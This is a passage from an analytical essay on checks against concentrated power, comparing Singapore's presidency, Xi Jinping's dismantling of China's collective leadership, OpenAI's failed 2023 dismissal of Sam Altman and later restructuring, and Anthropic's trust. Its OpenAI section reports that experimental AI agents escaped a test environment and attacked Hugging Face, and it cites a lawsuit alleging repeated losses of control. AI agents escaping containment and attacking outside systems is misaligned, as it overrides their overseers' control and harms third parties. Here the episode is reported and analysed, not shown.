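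Richard Hu, the finance minister, gave the government's different account in Parliament, published as *Issues Raised by President Ong Teng Cheong* (Hu, 1999). He said that Ong's office had asked for the list of property in June 1996 and received it within two months. Ong had claimed that officials wanted 52 man-years, or 52 years of one person's work, to produce it. According to Hu, the minutes recorded 56 man-years as the time needed to value some 50,000 parcels of land, many of them roads and drains.

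They also disagreed over the 1997 budget of the board that runs Singapore's compulsory savings scheme. The board expected a surplus of S$23 million and planned S$27 million of capital spending, so the president's advisers feared that it would use S$4 million of past reserves. The board replied that the S$23 million was already net of S$11 million in depreciation, an accounting charge rather than a cash payment. Adding the depreciation back leaves S$7 million after the capital spending (23 + 11 − 27). Ong eventually approved the budget, but he still worried that a wasteful government could hide its spending as investment.

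Hu was right about the arithmetic and had written records for the dates. But Ong's more general complaint holds despite both corrections. He could learn what the government was doing only from its own officials, and he thought some of them considered him a nuisance. Ong had spent over twenty years in the party and knew most of the ministers personally, so a president without those connections would probably have found out less.

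The president's formal powers are weaker than the word "veto" suggests. Prime Minister Goh told Parliament in the same debate that a veto is final only if a majority of the president's council of advisers supports it. Otherwise, two thirds of Parliament can override it, and the PAP has held more than that since independence. A two-thirds majority can also change the president's powers. Ong believed he could block one such amendment, but a special tribunal of three judges, to which the government referred the question at his request, ruled against him. Goh said the government had not yet given the president a veto over changes to these powers because the system might need more adjustment.

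Ong did not run again in 1999. He said the cabinet had decided not to support him, while Goh said the cabinet's only concern was Ong's cancer. The government's choice, S. R. Nathan, was the only candidate who qualified, and he became president without a vote. In 2016 the party changed the constitution again, tightening the rules for candidates from business and reserving some elections for ethnic groups that had not recently held the office. The government said it wanted minorities to have a fair chance at the presidency. Only Malay candidates could run in 2017, so Tan Cheng Bock, who had already announced that he would stand, was excluded. Again only one candidate qualified, a former PAP Speaker of Parliament.

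### "Ownself check ownself"

Singaporeans use the phrase "ownself check ownself" to mock the idea that the PAP can supervise itself. Few critics deny that the bureau catches corrupt people. Critics object that it catches individuals the party can do without, while the leaders decide what happens when someone questions them.

In 1996 Goh, the prime minister, looked into apartment purchases by Lee Kuan Yew and Lee Hsien Loong, who had each bought two at a discount from a company that Ong Beng Seng managed. He found no wrongdoing. In 2017 two of Lee Hsien Loong's siblings accused him of abusing his power in a dispute over their late father's house. He answered them in Parliament, where his party held nearly all the seats, and declined to set up an independent inquiry. Pritam Singh, an opposition member, compared this unfavourably with the openness shown in 1996. The accusations may have been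 baseless in both cases, but a finding of no wrongdoing is less convincing when the accused person's colleagues are the judges.

Michael Barr, in *The Ruling Elite of Singapore* (2014), argues that personal networks around the Lee family matter more than formal institutions. Careers run through a few elite schools, state scholarships, the army and the senior civil service, and people already in the network decide who advances. Both men chosen to succeed Lee Hsien Loong fit this description. Heng had been principal private secretary to Lee Kuan Yew, and Wong to Lee Hsien Loong. Lucien Wong, the attorney-general when prosecutors charged Iswaran, had been Lee Hsien Loong's personal lawyer. Nothing suggests that he shielded anyone, and people who share a background can still judge each other strictly. But if Barr is right, the cabinet, the civil service and the prosecution are less separate than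 their formal structure suggests.

Garry Rodan focuses more on people outside the elite. In *Participation without Democracy* (2018) he argues that the PAP invites criticism through channels it controls, such as public consultations and seats in Parliament for appointed members who belong to no party. These channels bring the government useful complaints without helping citizens organise against it. Freedom House's *Singapore* gives the country 19 out of 40 for political rights and finds that its laws constrain the growth of credible opposition parties. State money may also help the party. Jom reports that the budget of the People's Association, a state body that runs community events, tripled from S$389 million in 2010–11 to S$1,178 million in 2023–24. Defeated PAP candidates can serve as the association's local advisers, but opposition members of Parliament cannot.

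Defenders of self-policing can point to Singapore, which tied for fourth place out of 180 countries in Transparency International's 2019 index of perceived corruption. Ordinary residents benefit when officials award flats and contracts honestly, and this protects outsiders more than Mexico's rotating presidents did. But the index does not measure whether anyone can remove the government. The party also built much of the system while it still had serious rivals. It passed its main anti-corruption law in 1960, a year before the split that nearly brought it down. Like Myerson's leader before victory, it had good reason at the time to prove that it would keep its promises. To its credit, the party kept enforcing the law after its rivals had gone.

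Voters also still put some pressure on the party. In 2011 the PAP won 60% of the vote, its lowest share since independence. Although it lost only six of the 87 elected seats, Lee Kuan Yew and Goh left the cabinet within days, and the government later cut ministers' pay by more than a third. No official inquiry had led to changes this large.

The May 2025 election was the first since Iswaran's conviction and the first with Wong as leader. The PAP's share of the vote rose from 61% to almost 66%, and it won 87 of 97 seats. It also did better in the redrawn district that included much of Iswaran's old constituency, which it had won only narrowly in 2020. Voters may have rewarded the party for prosecuting its own minister, or they may have wanted stability during that spring's global trade dispute. Either way, the party stayed in power despite the scandal. No one knows whether Singapore's officials,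 police and army would serve a different government, because the PAP has never had to hand over to one.

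## China: collective leadership after Mao and its end under Xi Jinping

After Mao Zedong died in 1976, the leaders of China's Communist Party tried to prevent anyone from ruling as he had, and for more than thirty years they seemed to have succeeded. Xi Jinping, who became party leader in 2012, then removed most of their restraints without a coup, largely through the party's own procedures. How this happened matters outside China because the country is a contender for a lead in AI. Chinese politicians had no rival party to join, so any restraint on the leader had to come from his colleagues.

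### What Deng and his colleagues built

Mao's crash programme of industrialisation caused a famine that killed tens of millions of people. In the Cultural Revolution, which he began in 1966, he urged young radicals to turn on the party. Deng Xiaoping, whom Mao had purged twice, was the dominant leader by 1980. In a speech that August, *On the Reform of the System of Party and State Leadership* (1980), Deng announced that several leaders would stop holding more than one top post. Mao's successor, Hua Guofeng, would give up the premiership, and Deng and four other veterans would no longer be vice-premiers. Deng also attacked the concentration of power and lifelong tenure, as China Daily's *Aug 18, 1980* (2011) records. These principles served Deng's own interests because they weakened Hua.

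Power in the party narrows towards the top. A congress every five years elects a Central Committee of about 200 full members, above which are a Politburo of about 25 and its Standing Committee, which usually has seven. Over the next two decades the leaders adopted several restraints on whoever ran these bodies:

- A term limit. The 1982 constitution allowed the state president two consecutive five-year terms. But the presidency is largely ceremonial, and the constitution set no limit for the two posts that carry real power, general secretary of the party and chairman of the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces.
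- Retirement ages. In 1997 the party began retiring Politburo members at 70, and in 2002 it lowered the age to 68. Officials called this "seven up, eight down", because someone aged 67 could stay and someone aged 68 had to go. Gueorguiev (2018), in *Dictator's Shadow*, notes that no rule book contains it.
- Separate portfolios. Each member of the Standing Committee ran a different area of policy. A party document of 2007 explained that this was meant to prevent "arbitrary decision-making by a single top leader".
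- A successor chosen early, who joined the Standing Committee five or more years before taking over.

Deng stood outside this system. He never held the top party post, but he and a few other revolutionary veterans, known as the elders, could overrule the people who did. They forced out two general secretaries, Hu Yaobang in 1987 and Zhao Ziyang in 1989. Jamestown Foundation's *Terminal Authority* observes that Mao and Deng each survived serious challenges, while the party's second-ranking leaders repeatedly fell from power.

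The elders did restrain one another. *Balances, Norms and Institutions* (Fewsmith 2021) describes how Deng relied on Hu and Zhao to push his reforms while veterans such as Chen Yun, a conservative more senior than Deng, kept control of much of the party machine. Zhao, as premier, could not choose the head of the State Planning Commission, and Hu, though party leader, did not control the party's Propaganda Department.

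This balance did not protect outsiders. In 1989 Zhao opposed using the army against protesters in Beijing, but the elders overrode him. Soldiers killed hundreds of people, possibly thousands, and Zhao spent the rest of his life under house arrest.

### Evidence that the rules were working

Deng chose Jiang Zemin to replace Zhao, and he also chose Jiang's successor, Hu Jintao, who joined the Standing Committee in 1992 at the age of 49. In 1997 Jiang used the new retirement age to remove a rival, Qiao Shi, who then told senior party members that Deng had designated Hu and that the Standing Committee had agreed. Fewsmith argues that Jiang could not get out of the arrangement after that. Jiang handed the party leadership to Hu in 2002.

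Jiang still kept a good deal of power. He enlarged the Standing Committee from seven to nine members and put two more of his protégés on it. He stayed on as chairman of the military commission until 2004, and Hu never managed to appoint his own followers as its vice-chairmen.

Many scholars took the 2002 handover as a sign that rules now governed the succession. *Term Limits and Authoritarian Power Sharing* (Ma 2016) offered a theory of why the rules worked, along with statistical evidence. In this theory, a fixed term and a successor appointed in advance let the rest of the elite monitor the leader and act together against one who breaks the power-sharing bargain. The fixed term makes it obvious when a leader has overstayed. The successor has a personal reason to object and gives others someone to rally around.

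Ma used biographical data on the party's elite from 1982 to 2012 to test whether leaders shared power in practice, measuring each patron's influence by whether his associates won promotion. The serving leader and his rivals, meaning his predecessor and his heir apparent, had equal chances of getting their associates promoted, whereas a dominant leader's associates should have done best. The pattern was clearer after 2002, once the term limits had taken their full form.

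The result depends on identifying each official's patron, which is difficult because, as Gueorguiev points out, everyone in the party has to profess loyalty to the current leader. Mistakes would tend to hide a real difference between patrons. Ma also accepts that term limits are often adopted only when power is evenly balanced. Equal promotions may therefore have come from that balance, in which case the study could not show what would happen to the rules once the balance shifted.

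Svolik (2012) likewise described leadership changes in China as regular and institutionalised. In a passage that Fewsmith quotes, Svolik wrote that Xi, then the heir apparent, would be expected to serve at most two terms and to answer to institutions that balanced the party's two main coalitions. The book appeared in November 2012, the month Xi became general secretary.

### How Xi removed the restraints

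Three weeks after the congress that installed Xi, investigators detained a deputy party chief of Sichuan province. He was close to Zhou Yongkang, a retired Standing Committee member who had overseen the police and courts. By convention, current and former Standing Committee members were safe from prosecution. Zhou's arrest in July 2014 ended that convention. Two retired vice-chairmen of the military commission, both of whom Jiang had promoted, fell at around the same time. By the 2017 congress, the campaign against corruption had removed 17 full members of the Central Committee, compared with a previous record of four. Many of the accused were probably corrupt, but corruption was common in the party, so whoever decided whom to investigate could also choose which networks survived.

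Xi got around the separate portfolios without abolishing them. Gueorguiev lists 12 leading posts he held by 2018. Seven had existed under Hu and Jiang, and five were new. One of the new bodies was in charge of "comprehensively deepening reforms", which could cover anything from financial markets to pollution. Others dealt with national security, military reform, and network security and information technology. His colleagues kept their titles, but nothing in the party's rules stopped Xi from creating new bodies that cut across their work. A Chinese breakthrough in AI would probably fall within a field he already personally supervised.

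Two Politburo members, Sun Zhengcai and Hu Chunhua, were young enough to succeed Xi in 2022, and Gueorguiev links both to Hu Jintao. The party purged Sun a few months before the 2017 congress and left Hu Chunhua off the Standing Committee, so Xi began his second term without an heir. If Ma's theory is right, this was the decisive step, because opponents of a third term could have rallied around an heir.

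The party also changed how it picked its leaders in 2017. Before the two previous congresses, senior members had cast straw votes on Politburo candidates, but this time Xi interviewed 57 current and retired leaders himself. Only 78 of the 205 full members of the Central Committee (38%) kept their seats, compared with about half normally.

On 25 February 2018 the Central Committee proposed removing the limit on presidential terms. RANE's *China Constitutional Changes Enshrine Xi's Power for Years to Come* (2018) describes the timing as unusually early in the political calendar. The national legislature approved the change two weeks later by 2,958 votes to 2, but left the two-term limit on the premier in place.

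In October 2022 Xi took a third term as party leader at 69. Two members of the Standing Committee retired at 67, although the old retirement convention would have let them stay. General Zhang Youxia, an ally of Xi's, stayed on the military commission at 72. The Diplomat's *Old Faces Dominate China's 'New Era'* (2023) found that the new line-up left no room for a successor.

### The purges up to 2026

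By this time the purges were reaching people whom Xi had promoted. The 2022 congress produced a military commission of Xi and six generals, three of whom were purged between 2023 and 2025. In August 2026 the state removed two more, Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli, leaving two of the commission's seven members active, according to AsiaOne's *China removes 2 top generals from supreme military command body* (2026). The following month the Politburo expelled both men from the party and the armed forces. The official grounds were disloyalty and corruption, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *Xi purges top generals for 'disloyalty'*.

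The removals that June also included civilians, among them a former party chief of Xinjiang and a senior financial regulator, according to Phoebe Zhang's *China removes 6 generals from legislature amid ongoing anti-corruption drive* (2026). People's Daily's *Communique of the Fifth Plenary Session of the 20th Central Committee* (2026) reports that 162 full members attended the Central Committee's meeting in October. The party congress had elected 205 four years earlier, though illness and death may account for some of the gap.

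Zhang Shengmin, who helps run the military's internal discipline, is the only general left on the commission alongside Xi. He joined it in 2017 although he had never served on the Central Committee, which was normally required. ABC News' *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline* (2026) reports that he entered the Politburo at the October meeting, and that observers widely expect Xi to secure a fourth term in 2027.

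The Straits Times' *China's purges of top military commanders spur questions about war-waging ability* (2026) concludes that the removals tighten Xi's control of the armed forces but cast doubt on their readiness for war. Outsiders can't tell whether Zhang Youxia had resisted Xi or only become powerful enough to worry him. Either way, his colleagues did not save him, which is what one would expect in an established autocracy.

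### Why nobody stopped him

Collective leadership may have ended partly because the elite wanted a stronger leader. In *A Strong Leader for A Time of Crisis*, Baranovitch (2020) argues that China's rulers widely agreed that the regime faced a severe crisis and needed a strong leader. In *Autocracy Reborn*, Mattingly (2025) argues more generally that policy crises lead elites to hand power to strong leaders voluntarily, even at great risk to themselves.

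Party leaders had several reasons for alarm in 2012. Bo Xilai, the party chief of Chongqing, had campaigned in public for promotion until a murder case involving his wife brought him down. Hu Jintao's chief aide had organised an unauthorised vote to advance himself and others. An editor at the party's training school wrote that the country had made no progress in ten years of Hu's leadership, or had even gone backwards. Sharing power had left Hu too weak to do much about any of this, so the restraints on his power could look like the cause of the trouble.

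This explains the early arrests well. Fewsmith thinks Xi must have needed the consent of serving and retired leaders to go after Zhou and the two commanders. It explains the removal of term limits in 2018 less well, because people who wanted a clean-up had not necessarily agreed to a leader without a time limit. Their real opinions by then are also hard to discover, since opposing Xi had become dangerous. But if the argument is even partly right, people may suspend a rule that protects them in an emergency and later be unable to restore it. Fear of losing an AI race could persuade the members of an AI coalition to suspend their own protections in the same way.

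*When Can Dictators Go It Alone?* (Leber, Carothers and Reichert, 2023) looks instead at retired leaders. It uses data on leadership changes in authoritarian regimes to argue that a new leader is less likely to seize personal power if the outgoing generation can still supervise him. An earlier version, *When Do Dictators Go It Alone?* (2021), covered 60 leadership changes and compared China with Saudi Arabia, Russia and Vietnam. Atherton's *Archetypes of Autocracy* explains that by 2012 the elders who had kept Hu in check were old and mostly retired, and Hu was too unpopular to take their place. The Diplomat's *The End of Senior Politics in China* (2022) calls Xi the first leader since 1978 unconstrained by powerful elders.

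Hu also gave up the military commission at once, whereas Jiang had kept it for two years. Hu followed the succession rules most faithfully, which left him the least power to enforce them on Xi. On this account, a rule lasts only as long as people with independent power are willing to defend it. Mexico's ban on re-election outlived its founders partly because each generation of ambitious politicians was waiting for a turn. China also had politicians waiting for a turn, until Xi removed the likely heirs.

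The elders still had some influence in 2012, which is a difficulty for this account. At least three of the seven men on that year's Standing Committee had risen through Jiang's network. Leber and colleagues see the purges as a result of power Xi already had, while Fewsmith thinks the purges ended the elders' interference. Fewsmith's order of events seems more likely for the first two years, when Xi apparently still had to ask permission, though he had much less need to by 2017.

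Fewsmith argues that the norms never bound anyone, because China has no third party, such as an independent court, that could impose a rule on the winner of a power struggle. Leaders therefore kept the rules that suited them. For example, the party used an age limit of 70 to retire Qiao Shi, but Jiang, who was 71, stayed on. In 2002 the party lowered the limit to 68, which removed Li Ruihuan, another senior figure who had just reached that age.

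Jiang's handover to a man he had not chosen can't show that the rule had any force of its own, because Deng's decision and the influence of other leaders pushed him towards the same outcome. Xi's second term was a better test, since the written limit still applied but no group of colleagues was strong enough to insist on it.

Xi had the presidential term limit repealed even though he could have given up the presidency and ruled through his other two posts. That suggests a written rule matters somewhat even in a system like China's, perhaps because openly ignoring it would have been embarrassing. The repeal also tested Myerson's view that a clear rule can itself give a leader's allies power, because the whole country knew of the proposal two weeks before the vote. No senior leader publicly opposed it.

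## OpenAI: a board that dismissed its chief executive and lost

Unlike Xi's colleagues, the directors of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, moved against their leader. On 17 November 2023, four of them voted to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman. Within five days he had his job back and three of the four were leaving the board. OpenAI did not have a decisive lead and its staff could go to other companies, which limits what the case can show, but it is still the most direct test so far of whether a board can restrain the head of a leading AI company.

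### The structure in November 2023

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most tasks, would benefit everyone. Donations could not pay for enough computing power, so in 2019 the nonprofit created a for-profit arm, whose terms OpenAI (2019) describes. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and the nonprofit would get anything above that. Investors and employees signed agreements that put the mission before their returns. Only a minority of directors could own stakes in the for-profit arm, and those directors could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

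OpenAI's nonprofit owned a company that managed all the for-profit entities, so the nonprofit's board had the final say over everything (Aprill, Loui and Horwitz 2024, *Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries*). Microsoft owned 49% of one of those entities, but its $13 billion investment did not give it a seat on the board (Fortune 2023), and the directors could act without consulting Microsoft.

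A majority of directors could add or remove board members. *Non-profit motives*, an article from the week after the dismissal, described the board as answerable only to itself. State attorneys general could enforce a charity's purposes in court, but they had no say over who ran it. The board had six members: Altman, the company's president Greg Brockman, its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three independent directors, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. Four votes were enough to dismiss Altman only because three other directors had left earlier in 2023.

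### Five days

The board's short public explanation was that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", which made it harder for the directors to do their job (OpenAI, 2023). Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, found out a minute before the public did. The directors also removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned the same day. Three more people left within hours, including the director of research, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023).

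Neither of the people the board chose to succeed Altman took its side. The board first made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In* recounts that she used the position to work for Altman's return. On Sunday the directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming company Twitch, who threatened to resign unless they gave him evidence of wrongdoing.

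On Monday Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI laboratory at Microsoft. That day OpenAI's employees published a letter threatening to join them unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. They said Microsoft had promised jobs to everyone. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed, including Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal the previous Friday and now said he regretted it.

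The employees also had money at stake. They were about to sell some of their shares to investors in a deal that valued the company at $80–90 billion, and the dismissal put the sale in doubt. Aprill and colleagues suggest that the letter might have meant more if the people signing it had not wanted to sell their shares.

The two sides reached a deal on Tuesday night. Altman returned as chief executive. Sutskever, McCauley and Toner left the board, D'Angelo stayed, and two new directors joined: Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, who became chairman, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary. The departing directors won two concessions: Altman and Brockman would stay off the new board, and someone independent would investigate what had happened. Altman got his seat back in March 2024, when the investigation ended.

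### Why formal authority failed

In June 2023 Altman told an interviewer, "The board can fire me, I think that's important." After he was reinstated, the philosopher Toby Ord commented that the board had turned out to be unable to fire him (Guest and Meaker, 2023, *Sam Altman’s Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse*).

The directors controlled Altman's title and the legal entities that owned the models. But developing and running the models took researchers, data centres and a great deal of money. The researchers were ready to follow Altman. Microsoft supplied the data centres and much of the money, and it already had a licence to use most of OpenAI's technology. If the directors had held out, they would have kept a company with almost no staff, while its former employees continued their work at Microsoft.

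Four of the six directors formed a majority, but board votes were a poor measure of power as the coalition models define it. Most of the power lay with the staff, who had an unusually good exit option. An OpenAI engineer could move to Microsoft and keep the same colleagues and boss, whereas an ambitious politician who left Mexico's PRI lost access to the state's money. Altman also had an exit option, and his allies used theirs against the people trying to restrain him.

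This is evidence for Boix and Svolik over Myerson on where a council's power comes from. The rule allowing the board to dismiss Altman was clear and widely known, but the staff still did not accept the decision. Myerson's point that allies must learn of a leader's cheating together does help explain why the staff united so quickly behind Altman. OpenAI's directors kept their evidence secret, so employees had little to go on except Altman's popularity and the growing list of signatures. Toner later said the directors had acted in secret because they expected Altman to undermine them if he found out. Publishing the evidence after the dismissal might have won over some staff, but the share sale would have been in danger either way.

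### Rival accounts of the dismissal

In a May 2024 interview, Toner said that the board had learned about the release of ChatGPT from Twitter, that Altman had not told it he owned OpenAI's startup fund, and that he had given it inaccurate information about safety procedures. She also said he had tried to push her off the board over a paper she had co-written. According to Aprill and colleagues, the paper described how ChatGPT's release had led competitors to rush and to get around their own safety reviews. Toner has nonetheless denied that the directors wanted to slow OpenAI down.

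The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. OpenAI published only a summary of the firm's findings, in March 2024. The firm concluded that the directors had lost trust in Altman and had acted within their discretion, but that his conduct had not required them to dismiss him. It also found that they had not acted out of concern about product safety or the company's finances.

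Sutskever testified about the events in October 2025, in a deposition for a lawsuit by Elon Musk. He had written the independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying and of setting executives against one another. He had considered removing Altman for at least a year, and had waited until most of the board was not obviously friendly with Altman. Much of the evidence came from Murati, and Sutskever had not checked it with the other people involved. He thought the process had been rushed because the board was inexperienced. He also testified that during the crisis the directors had discussed a merger with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken over OpenAI.

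These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because in all of them the directors had stopped believing what Altman told them. A board that gets false information about safety procedures can lose trust in a chief executive without objecting to any particular product, so WilmerHale's finding on safety does not refute Toner. Both had reasons to slant their accounts, since Toner was defending her own decision and WilmerHale's clients owed their seats to the deal that brought Altman back. Sutskever's testimony is harder to dismiss because it supports the complaint about Altman while making Sutskever's own side look careless. If it is accurate, Murati supplied much of the case against Altman and was working for his return within two days. She may have changed her mind about him or decided the company could not survive without him.

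### What staff did with their power

OpenAI's employees decided the outcome by overruling the only body with a legal duty to put humanity's interests first. They did so to restore a leader whose plans for growth would also make them richer. The case shows that staff can have power over an AI company, but it offers little encouragement to anyone who hopes they will use it to restrain the company.

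Far fewer employees later tried to push the company the other way. Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had together led a team working on how to control AI much smarter than people, both left in May 2024. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and OpenAI dissolved the team. That month journalists revealed that departing employees had to promise never to criticise the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the requirement once it became public. In June, eleven current and former OpenAI employees signed an open letter asking AI companies to let staff raise concerns without retaliation.

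The *OpenAI Report Card*, a hostile audit by campaigners, lists four safety teams that OpenAI dissolved over roughly two years. The last was the Preparedness team, disbanded shortly before OpenAI's AI agents attacked another company in July 2026. People who resign a few at a time have little of the leverage that 700 people had together. They are like the captains in Myerson's model whose leader deals with each separately. Even the 700 would lose their leverage if AI systems could do their jobs.

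Toner and McCauley concluded in a 2024 article that companies cannot reliably govern themselves under the pressure of profit, and that governments have to step in. Taylor and Summers rejected their account of OpenAI, but public officials did become more important over the next two years.

### The conversion of 2025

OpenAI's investors wanted a more conventional company. In October 2024 they invested $6.6 billion on terms that let them turn the money into debt if OpenAI did not restructure within two years. OpenAI's first restructuring plan would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business.

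Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, began a review that month. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that under Delaware law she represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". After pressure from her and from California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, OpenAI agreed in May 2025 to leave the nonprofit in control. Musk, former employees and campaigners had also attacked the plan, so the change was not due to the officials alone. But the officials could refuse to approve the restructuring, and neither Altman nor his staff could remove them.

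OpenAI completed the conversion that October. The for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation, a company that must pursue a stated public mission as well as profit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the shares, worth about $130 billion. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest. The conversion removed the limits on investors' returns. According to Fortune (2025), Microsoft also gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's computing power, so a future board would depend less on a single partner.

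The two attorneys general agreed not to object if certain conditions were met. The main conditions appear in Delaware's announcement and in a memorandum that the California Attorney General's Office (2025) signed with OpenAI. These conditions differ in who has to act.

| Power | Who has to use it |
|---|---|
| Appoint and remove the company's directors | The foundation's board |
| Stop the release of a model, even one within the company's own risk limits | The foundation's safety and security committee |
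| Decide safety questions without considering shareholders' profits | The company's board |
| Examine a planned change of control or mission, with 21 days' notice | California's attorney general |
| Meet the company's senior managers every quarter | California's attorney general |
| Receive advance notice of significant changes in governance | Delaware's attorney general |

The foundation controls the company only while it holds a special class of shares, and the foundation's board decides whether to give them up. California's attorney general must receive advance notice of a change of control, but the memorandum does not give him a veto. If he objected, he would probably have to go to court.

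The foundation's directors also mostly supervise themselves. Nine of the eleven, including Altman, sit on the company's board too. The memorandum required a second director, besides safety committee chair Zico Kolter, to serve only on the foundation's board. In September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline, the foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI and later advised the US government. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) notes that he also joined the safety committee. If replacing the company's directors takes a simple majority, he and Kolter would need four more votes, all from people who sit on both boards. Anthropic, by contrast, has given a separate trust the power to elect directors.

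Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. Dismissing Altman was an obvious attempt to do so, although the attempt's failure supports his point. Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had opposed the first plan, gives a mixed assessment. It credits the final agreement with keeping a promise from OpenAI's charter to stop competing with and start helping a safety-minded project that comes close to AGI first. But the nonprofit no longer has the right to govern AGI once OpenAI develops it. If OpenAI gained a decisive lead, that right would have mattered more than any other.

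### Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI and gave it $38 million in its first years. He sued Altman and Brockman, alleging that they had turned a charity into a money-making business without his knowledge. The Flaw's *Fiduciary Duties, Public Benefit, and Profits* describes a brief that the law professor Lawrence Lessig filed for former employees who supported the nonprofit's side of the argument. Musk had also named Bonta in the suit, but Bonta did not join in, and in February 2025 he asked the court to dismiss him from it.

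The case went to trial in Oakland in April 2026. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the nine jurors took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was only advisory, but the judge accepted it on 18 May and dismissed Musk's claims. The court therefore never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. Musk said he would appeal, according to The Free Press Journal.

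The suit failed to restrain OpenAI, but it produced Sutskever's testimony and revealed that Altman had personal stakes worth more than $2 billion in companies that did business with OpenAI. The *OpenAI Report Card* lists a $20 billion contract with the chip maker Cerebras, in which Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo all owned shares. The 2019 rules allowed only directors without stakes in OpenAI to vote on conflicts between profit and mission, but they did not cover stakes in its suppliers.

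### The checks in 2026

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's experimental AI agents got out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack lasted about two and a half days. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face got in touch.

State officials responded faster than any court had in Musk's case. In August, 15 Republican attorneys general told Altman to preserve records (Mack 2026, *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records*). Bonta served a subpoena on 30 September. Jennings served one too, a year after approving the restructuring (Baker 2026, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*). In mid-November Bonta sued the company and the foundation that is supposed to control it.

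The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models without proper safeguards despite knowing the models were dangerous, and misled the public about it. It also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The court has not ruled on these allegations.

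Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) reports that Bonta wants an injunction and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000, which is trivial for a company worth $500 billion a year earlier. A court could count violations much more broadly, but an injunction that changed how OpenAI tests its models would still matter more than the penalties.

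The internal checks had less visible effect. OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models on 25 September and resumed on 1 October. The foundation's safety committee may have contributed to that decision, but as far as the public knows, it has never used its power to stop a release. Dismissing Altman or halting a dangerous model still depends on the foundation's directors, and after 2023 they have to consider that the staff might not accept such a decision. Public officials can investigate, sue and contest a change of control, but they mostly act after the event.

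Officials also depend on insiders for information. Bonta accuses OpenAI of answering his subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. President Ong had a similar problem with Singapore's officials. Unlike Ong, a prosecutor can ask a judge to order the company to hand over its records, but the judge may take months to decide. Some insiders have spoken up without an order. The complaint quotes current and former OpenAI employees who warned that faster AI progress could soon lead to a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control.

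## Anthropic: a trust that elects directors, and commitments that can be changed

Most of the OpenAI Foundation's directors also sit on the board of the company they are supposed to oversee. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, keeps the two roles further apart. In 2023 its founders, who had left OpenAI, gave a separate body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to elect some of the company's directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, an article by the trust's legal designers on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, calls it a modest experiment.

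### The trustees and their share

The trust has five seats. Anthropic chose the first trustees. According to Anthropic's announcement of one appointment, trustees serve one-year terms, and sitting trustees choose new ones after consulting the company. Trustees hold no shares in Anthropic.

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that the trust had four members and an empty seat in October 2026. The four are Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Only Shah remains from the first five trustees, who included Paul Christiano, the safety researcher now on the OpenAI Foundation's board. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks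 the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety.

The trust's power comes from a single share, called Class T, which lets it elect and remove four of Anthropic's seven directors. It gained this power in stages, and its fourth director, Vas Narasimhan, joined only in April 2026. Another of the four resigned the next month, and the seat was still empty in late October. The trust therefore had a majority of the seats but only three of the six serving directors. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) found that the company's charter at that time let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break ties.

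Trustees also receive some information that the public does not, including advance notice of certain actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model to someone else. Anthropic's 2025 safety policy also called for the chief executive to share the reports behind some release decisions with the board and the trust before going ahead. It is unclear how much else the trustees can demand. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, says the trust can block important decisions under rules that Anthropic has not disclosed.

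### Who can overrule the trust

Anthropic said in 2023 that most changes to the trust would need the trustees' agreement, but that under a "failsafe" a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without it. Anthropic did not say how large that majority had to be. loops found no such mechanism in the charter and concluded that it must be in the trust's own agreement, which was still secret in early October 2026.

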